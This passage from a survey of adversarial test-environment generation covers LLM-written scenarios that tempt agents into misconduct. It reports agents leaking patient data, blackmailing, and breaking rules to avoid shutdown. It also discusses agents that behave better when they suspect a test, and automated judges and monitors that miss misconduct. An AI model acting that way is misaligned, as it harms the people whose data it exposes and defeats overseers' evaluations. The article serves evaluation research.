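*SimWorld Studio* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that move through realistic streets and buildings. A language model writes code for Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. A program checks each scene for overlapping or floating objects, and a second model judges from screenshots whether the scene matches the request. In one case, the program detected five collisions in a maze, and the second model scored the maze one out of five because the way was blocked. The first model then removed the surplus containers and saved the procedure for later use.

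The language model alone scored 0.16 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Purpose-built tools raised the score to 0.45, the two checks added 0.10, and letting the model save its own procedures added another 0.21.

The navigating agent, another language model, learns by writing down rules after its failures, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it. Its weights don't change. When it masters one of eight difficulty levels, the next batch of worlds is harder. On a separate navigation benchmark, agents from this curriculum succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% after training at a fixed difficulty and 50% with no training. Difficulty depends only on the length of the route and the density of obstacles, so the curriculum still adapts only two numbers. The language model that writes the worlds decides how to build each scene, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came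 from that.

### Writing scenarios that tempt an agent

Researchers also use language models to write situations in which an agent might deceive people, leak data or resist its operators. Anthropic had earlier tested for such behaviour in a simulated office email system, using a few scenarios written by hand. Two studies from early 2026 automate the writing.

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) generated workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful. In one example, a hospital is overwhelmed and staff are waiting for an AI agent to summarise patient records. One of the agent's tools can upload files to an outside service, and the agent fails the test if it sends the records there to save time.

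The process starts with a motive, such as taking shortcuts, and a type of misconduct. A language model writes an outline with a problem, a tempting fact, an acceptable action and an unacceptable one. It then expands the outline into a background, message logs and working Python tools. The acceptable action has a similar purpose to a reference policy, since misconduct means little if the agent had no alternative. But the process doesn't run that action to check that it solves the problem.

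After near-duplicates are removed, a judge model checks whether each scenario is realistic, relevant to the motive and free of harmful instructions. It also checks whether the agent can find the tempting fact and whether the tools make sense. Of 2,500 candidates, 1,396 remained.

Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models took the unacceptable action in 20.9% of scenarios, ranging from 10.7% for Claude 4.5 to 25.6% for a small Qwen model. The rate was 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data and 0.3% for blackmail. Results also depended on the format of the test. When asked for an opinion, GPT-4.1 called the unacceptable action ethical in 3% of cases. It preferred that action to the acceptable one in 14%, and took it in 20% when it could act.

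*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write sharper dilemmas. One model proposes a story in which the agent must break a rule to succeed at its task or avoid being shut down. A second model scores the conflict, and a third rewrites the story until the score is high enough. The agent is then given six tools, three acceptable and three not, and another model simulates the environment's response to each step.

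The ten models tested as agents ended the task with the forbidden action in 22% to 98% of runs, and eight of them did so in more than 65%. Each model's 400 runs were 25 repetitions of only 16 scenarios, so the results depend heavily on those scenarios. The rate also varied with the simulated environment's reaction, from 64% when it rejected violations outright to 99% when it gave only mild warnings. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, but it also wrote the scenarios and simulated the environment, so its result is especially hard to interpret.

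Neither study searches for failures in the way the maze and football studies do. Chen and colleagues generate and filter scenarios without reference to the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues optimise each story to raise the judge's score for the sharpness of the dilemma. Their simulated surroundings react to the agent, but are designed to keep the story consistent, not to find the reply most likely to make the agent fail. A tester could turn either method into a failure search by feeding the agent's misconduct rate back to the writer, as COvolve does with success rates.

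### Errors by the judge

A maze program can check directly whether the agent reached the goal, but Chen and colleagues' scenarios use GPT-4o to read the whole run and judge whether the agent misbehaved. As a check, people also judged 60 runs, and they agreed with GPT-4o about misconduct in 95% of them.

This means about three disagreements. If around 20% of runs involve misconduct, 60 runs contain about 12 cases, so three errors in the same direction would shift the estimate by a quarter. That is tolerable for describing a common problem but not for finding a rare one. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches every case but also flags 5% of the harmless runs. The judge will flag ten real cases and about 50 false ones, so more than 80% of the flagged runs will be harmless.

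The judge's error rate probably varies with the type of misconduct. It reported blackmail in only 0.3% of runs, so it can't have raised many false alarms there. It is less clear whether a hurried upload counts as a privacy violation, and a sample of 60 is too small to check each type separately. A search would make the problem worse because, as with the robot simulators, it would tend to select scenarios that the judge misclassifies. People would need to check the scenarios it found as well as a random sample.

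Other automated checks can be much less accurate. Chen and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, on 400 runs by GPT-4.1, about 80 of which involved misconduct. Llama Guard flagged six runs, and GPT-4o considered only one of those to be misconduct.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem when scoring the outcome by labelling every tool in advance and recording which one ends the task. But the labels come from the model that generated the tools, and the agent can't invent its own solution. The agent also gets equal numbers of proper and improper tools, which is rare in a real office and might lead it to suspect a test.

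### Agents that may recognise a test

A maze agent has no idea that someone is testing it. A language model has read about AI safety tests and may recognise one from an implausible company or a conveniently placed secret. If it behaves differently as a result, the measured failure rate is

s × f_test + (1 − s) × f_real

where s is the share of runs in which it believes it is in a test, and f_test and f_real are its failure rates when it does and doesn't believe this. Suppose an agent misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and suspects a test in 70% of runs. The tester measures 7.4%, although the rate would be 20% in use if the agent took everything there to be real.

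Chen and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4.1 that its situation was real or simulated changed how often it misbehaved. It misbehaved in 21.25% of 400 scenarios when told it was working in a live system, 18.75% when told it was in a simulation and 20% when told neither. They conclude that the framing matters, but the real and simulated versions differ by only ten scenarios, and changing the randomness of the model's output, which they consider unimportant, moved the rate between 18.5% and 20.5%. The experiment also doesn't show what GPT-4.1 believed, because a model told that everything is real may doubt it.

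An agent's ability to recognise tests could become more of a problem when testers search for scenarios that produce misconduct. If the agent becomes reckless when it thinks nothing is at stake, the search will favour scenarios that look artificial, and the misconduct it finds may be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in real work. The search will favour realistic scenarios, as testers want, if the agent instead behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

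This kind of recklessness can still do real harm if the agent wrongly believes it is in a test. Suppose a tester asks an agent to break into a network and says the network is simulated, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. If the agent trusts the prompt over the evidence, it could attack a real company's computers. A test of such agents should therefore include worlds in which the prompt says everything is simulated but the evidence increasingly suggests it is real, and record whether the agent stops.

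## Can an optimised world serve as an evaluation?

An optimiser picks a world because the agent does badly there, so a tester can't treat the result as an average over random worlds. The meaning of the result depends on how the search worked, and the eight searches in this table worked very differently.

| Case | What varies | Search objective | Search method | Runs per world | Guard against impossible worlds | Result |
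|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Agent | Race track or harvest map, from 10 numbers | Lowest or highest reward | CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation | 8 | Racing: nearest ordinary track; harvest: none | Examples, retrained agents |
| Ruderman and colleagues | Maze walls | Lowest expected reward | Gradient-free search | Several | Simplified maze that a person can check | Examples |
| Uesato and colleagues | Track shape or starting pose | Highest predicted failure rate | Learned predictor | 1 | Ordinary tracks; poses from another agent's successful runs | An example or a failure rate |
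| MADRID | Positions of 20 players and the ball | Regret against 51 reference policies | Quality-diversity archive | 4 with each policy | A reference policy must do better | Collection |
| PAIRED | Walls, start and goal | Antagonist's best return minus protagonist's average | Trained designer network | Several by each agent | No reward for the designer if both agents fail | Trained agent |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Walls, start and cheese | Exact or estimated regret | Replay or ACCEL | Repeated during training | No regret if the cheese is out of reach | Trained agent |
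| Q-DEG | Table-top scene, from 25 numbers | Share of failures, or zero if all runs fail | CMA-ES with an archive | 4 | At least one success | Collection, repaired model |
| COvolve | Code of the world | Lowest success rate of a policy mixture | GPT-5.2 edits the code | 100 | Fixed solvability checks | Worlds and a policy mixture |

Only the driving and humanoid study by Uesato and colleagues produces a failure rate. PAIRED and the cheese experiments used optimised worlds to train agents, which the researchers then tested separately.

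The number of runs needed in each world depends on what the tester reports. One run per world is enough for Uesato's estimator because it averages over hundreds or thousands of worlds. A tester who reports a single world as the agent's worst needs many runs in that world.

### Four claims a tester might make

The easiest claim to support is that the agent *can* fail, because one world in which it fails and could have succeeded is enough. Ruderman's simplified mazes and MADRID's football positions provide such worlds, and the World Agent's worst race track probably does too. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester who knew every world's failure rate would find a failure soonest by repeatedly running the agent in the world with the highest rate. That is the best possible test of whether the agent can fail, but it doesn't measure how the agent performs in other worlds.

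Estimating *how often* the agent fails requires a distribution of ordinary worlds and a correction for the search's bias towards hard ones. Uesato's study and the tests of driverless cars with trained traffic use importance sampling to make this correction. An archive such as MADRID's can't provide it, because the share of bad worlds in the archive depends on how long the search ran and which worlds it kept.

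To show that one agent is *safer than another*, a tester has to run both on the same distribution or in the same worlds. Uesato's comparison of 50 humanoid agents does this, and so does the World Agent's test of its original and retrained racers on random tracks. The result can still depend on the mix of worlds. If agent A fails in 10% of rainy worlds and never in fog, while agent B fails in 10% of foggy worlds and never in rain, then A is safer only if fog is more common than rain. The mix doesn't matter if one agent does at least as well as the other in every kind of world. It is therefore useful that Rutherford and colleagues also compared training methods on a shared sample of worlds, to see how far one dominated another.

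Only a search that covers every world can establish that an agent has no serious failure. This is sometimes possible in a small space, such as the 122 positions of the cheese in one maze. Otherwise a tester can say that the failure rate is probably below some bound, such as 3/n after n random runs without a failure, or that a search of known strength found no failure. Neither statement rules out rare failures, and an agent with a failure rate of one in 100,000 will still fail about ten times in a million runs.

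All four claims are about simulated worlds. Applying them to real use requires an accurate simulator and, for a language model, some assurance that it doesn't behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

### When a failure is the agent's fault

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines an avoidable failure for agents whose actions can have several possible outcomes. A policy is safe from a given state if none of its possible runs from there reaches a failure state, such as a collision. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe from it. A bug is a safe state from which the tested policy is not safe. For example, a state is a bug if the agent could stop before hitting a wall but accelerates towards it. It is not a bug if another car will hit the agent whatever it does.

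In symbols, let V(s) be 1 if a policy's runs from state s can reach an unsafe state, and 0 if they can't. With π for the tested policy and V* for the lowest value that any policy can achieve, s is a bug if

V^π(s) − V*(s) = 1

This is a kind of regret that looks at the worst possible outcome instead of the average.

A bug at state s shows that something went wrong after s, but not when. Suppose a car on a straight, narrow road needs 25 metres to stop, and it accelerates into a wall that it could see from 100 metres away. Every state in the first 75 metres is a bug, because the car could still have stopped. So are earlier states, such as the moment it turned the last corner. Jain and colleagues call a decision a "fault" only if it takes the agent from a safe state to one where no policy can guarantee safety. In this example, the fault is the decision to keep going with 25 metres left.

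Their program searches for faults by working backwards from the crash and checking at each state whether a safe policy exists. One run can contain several faults, because an agent may get into danger, escape by luck and then make another mistake. The program can also restrict the search to policies that differ from the tested one in at most one decision per run. If one of those is safe, changing a single decision would have prevented the failure, which is useful to an engineer. In the experiments, the program often found a safe alternative very quickly. Confirming a fault was harder, because that also requires proving that no safe policy exists after the decision.

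The table compares this definition with regret and with Q-DEG's requirement of an occasional success. Avoiding a crash counts as 1 and crashing as 0.

| Situation | Bug? | Regret | Occasional success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car rams the agent whatever it does | No | 0 | No |
| The agent always drives into a wall | Yes | 1 | No |
| The agent drives into a wall in half its runs | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
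| On ice, the agent crashes in 40% of runs and the best driver in 1% | No | 0.39 | Yes |
| The agent chooses at random between two identical roads, one of which ends at a cliff | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |

Requiring an occasional success leaves out the agent that always drives into a wall, the clearest failure in the table. The definition of a bug doesn't cover the agent on ice, because even the best driver might crash there. If every action in a simulator carried a tiny risk, no state would be safe and no agent would have bugs. Jain and colleagues also don't test whether the agent reaches the goal, so a car that never moves passes if nothing can hit it. Regret handles both cases better, provided the return includes progress towards the goal.

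All three criteria penalise the agent for choosing the wrong one of two identical-looking roads, as regret does in the T-shaped maze. Jain and colleagues assume that the policy sees the full state. Comparison with a reference policy can mislead in the same way, because a policy that always turns left will look better than the agent whenever the left road is safe. The tester can catch this by also running both policies in the mirror image of the world, where the reference policy drives off the cliff every time.

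A complete proof of safety is out of reach for most simulators, but a single successful run may be enough to show that success is possible. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this idea to test agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros. A program tries sequences of actions, backing up whenever Mario dies, until it completes the level. The places where it had to back up mark situations in which a wrong move can make death certain. Each test replays the successful run up to a point near one of these places, then lets the agent take over. The tests don't start the agent in positions that are already lost, because any agent would fail there, whatever its policy.

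This method needs only a simulator that the program can run many times. But the program could fail any number of times while searching for a successful run, so it had information about dangers that Mario could not yet see. A successful run by a person or another agent with the same view of the screen as the tested agent would be fairer evidence that the tested agent should have survived.

If the agent itself is the only available reference, a tester should give it more than four chances. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* includes a formula for the number of repetitions needed to see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c:

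n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, 90% confidence takes 22 runs.

### Why the worst score needs fresh runs

Suppose a search tries 1,000 worlds, and the agent's true failure rate is 50% in each. With four runs per world, the agent will fail every run in about 62 worlds, since 0.5⁴ is 1/16. Eight runs per world, as in the race-track example, would still leave about four such worlds. The search will report one of these as a world where the agent always fails. Q-DEG's rule, which scores total failure as zero, doesn't prevent such errors, because with four runs per world about 250 worlds would tie for its highest possible score, with three failures each.

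Q-DEG's results contain an example. Every scene in its test sets had produced at least one failure in four runs, so the success rate during the search was at most 75%. The unrepaired π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time when it was run again in the held-out scenes found by random changes, so some of the failures that had put those scenes in the test set were bad luck.

MADRID never rescores a world after storing it, so a lucky score can stay in its archive indefinitely. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy are equally good from some position, and each match ends with a goal that either side is equally likely to score. The true regret is 0, but an estimate from four matches with each policy will be 1 or more about 14% of the time. Some of the worlds in which a weaker policy seemed to do better than TiZero may be the result of such luck, although the replays show that many of TiZero's mistakes are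 real.

The remedy is to run the agent again in the selected worlds with new random seeds and report only the new results. Rutherford and colleagues do this for the worst random worlds. With a hundred new runs, the standard error is about five percentage points when the true failure rate is 50%. The tester also has to report every world that was rerun, because reporting only the worst one would bring back part of the bias. For example, if 20 worlds all have a true failure rate of 50% and each is rerun 100 times, the highest measured rate will be about 59%.

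Fresh runs needn't add much to the total. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for small changes to an agent's camera images rather than for worlds, but it faces the same problem with noise. It first scores each candidate with a few runs that take little compute, then tests the most promising ones over more episodes. Its score also penalises results that vary a lot between runs.

Rerunning the agent doesn't help if the simulator is deterministic and the world fixes every detail, since each run will be identical. The failure is real, but it may depend on those exact details. Moving each object by a centimetre and running the agent again would show whether it also fails in slightly different worlds.

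### Comparing agents that different searches attacked

Suppose agents A and B each fail every time in 5% of worlds, and their failures are unrelated. A search against A returns 100 worlds where A always fails. B fails in about five of them, so it appears to be 20 times as safe. A search against B would give the opposite result. Rerunning the agents in the same worlds would not correct this, because A's failures there are real. The comparison is unfair because the search selected only worlds where A fails.

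This affects the repair results for Q-DEG. The held-out scenes came from three searches, all of which targeted the unrepaired model. A different model with the same overall failure rate would probably have done better in those scenes, because its failures would have been in other scenes. This can't explain all the results, since π0-FAST did slightly worse on the hard scenes after training on the runs from plain CMA-ES. Comparisons among the repaired versions are fairer, because no search targeted any of them.

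To compare agents fairly, the tester runs a separate search for each one, with the same budget and several random seeds. The tester then pools equal numbers of worlds from each search and runs every agent in all of them. In the example, A and B would each fail in about 52% of the pooled worlds, which correctly shows no difference between them.

Comparing only the search results is much less reliable because, as with COvolve, each run produces different worlds. If one agent fails 80% of the time in the worst world found for it and another fails 60% of the time, the second agent may be safer, or its search may have missed worse worlds.

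Searches with equal budgets can differ in strength. Uesato's predictor learns from an agent's failures during training, so it has less to learn from when the agent rarely failed. The search against that agent may be weaker, which may make the agent look safer than it is. Running each agent in the worlds found for the others helps correct for this.

Conditions can also change between tests on physical robots. The Q-DEG trials on the real arm alternated between models so that a change such as different lighting or a loose joint would not affect only one of them.

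### When the search finds nothing

The more likely a search is to find a failure that exists, the more we learn when it finds none. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent has a serious weakness of a certain kind, and a search finds nothing. If the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. If it would find one 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 26%.

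The result can depend heavily on the strength of the search. On 26 Atari games, WMAttack caused an average normalised loss of reward of 1.034, compared with 0.497 for a baseline search with the same budget. On 20 simulated control tasks, the figures were 0.682 and 0.319. Both searches were run on the same agents, so a tester who had used only the baseline would have thought them about half as vulnerable. COvolve's worlds also became simpler when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-5.2.

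Developers can measure a search's strength by running it on agents with planted faults. Software developers similarly insert small errors into a program to see whether their tests catch them. For example, a developer could make a maze agent stop moving whenever the maze contains a locked door and the shortest route is longer than 30 steps. The developer can adjust such conditions so that a fault appears in as few as one maze in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The people running the search should not know what the faults are, or they may adjust the search to find them.

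If the search finds all of 20 varied faults, the tester can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of faults of the same general kind, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. If it finds only the common ones, the tester learns how rare a fault must be for the search to miss it.

Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. An added rule takes effect abruptly, so the agent behaves normally in every maze that almost meets the rule's condition, and a search that relies on near misses has none to guide it. A weakness that the network learned is more likely to show up first as hesitation or a longer route. Planted faults can also be too easy to find, because developers plant the kinds of fault they can think of.

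Training can produce more natural examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice that ran to the corner instead of the cheese, and the researchers knew exactly which mazes would reveal this wrong goal. A tester could run a search on such a mouse without giving the search any information about the goal. Where failures are common enough, a tester could also compare the search with a very long random test, as Uesato and colleagues did with 20 million humanoid episodes.

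### Worlds that have already been used

An agent may have memorised the worlds it trained on, so they no longer work as tests. Held-out worlds from the same search, such as Q-DEG's, are better tests, and worlds from a different search are better still. The hardest test is a new search against the retrained agent, because it can find weaknesses that the retraining created.

A world can also lose value as a test if developers use it to choose between agents, even if it never appears in training. Suppose a developer has 50 versions of an agent, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and runs each 100 times. The best version will show a failure rate of about 4% by luck. Choosing the agent with the best score therefore makes failures look too rare, while choosing the world with the worst score has the opposite effect. The developer needs fresh runs of the chosen version, preferably in new worlds.

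The same thing can happen across a whole research field. Study after study has used the mazes Labyrinth, Maze and Sixteen Rooms. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* used them as validation mazes, which researchers use to compare versions of a method during development. If researchers keep the versions that do best on these mazes, the methods can gradually become fitted to the mazes, even if no agent trains there. Generating new test worlds for each study avoids this, provided the generator can produce structures as demanding as the hand-made ones.

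### Reporting a test

A tester could report a search in the following way:

1. Before starting, write down the claim to be tested, what counts as a failure, what the search may vary and how many runs it may use.
2. Run the search several times, with the same budget for each agent. Run it on agents with planted faults too, and report how many it finds and how rare they are.
3. Choose the finalists by a fixed rule, then run the agent again in all of them with new random seeds. Report the number of failures and runs for every finalist, and leave out the search scores.
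4. For each finalist, say what shows that success was possible, such as a reference policy's run or a proof. List worlds that nobody has solved separately instead of deleting them.
5. When comparing agents, run all of them in the pooled worlds and show the results separately for each search that supplied worlds.
6. Report the failure rate in ordinary worlds separately, with its margin of error and the distribution it assumes.
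7. Publish the worlds and seeds so that others can replay the failures. Mark any world that has influenced training or the choice of agent, and find new ones for the next test.
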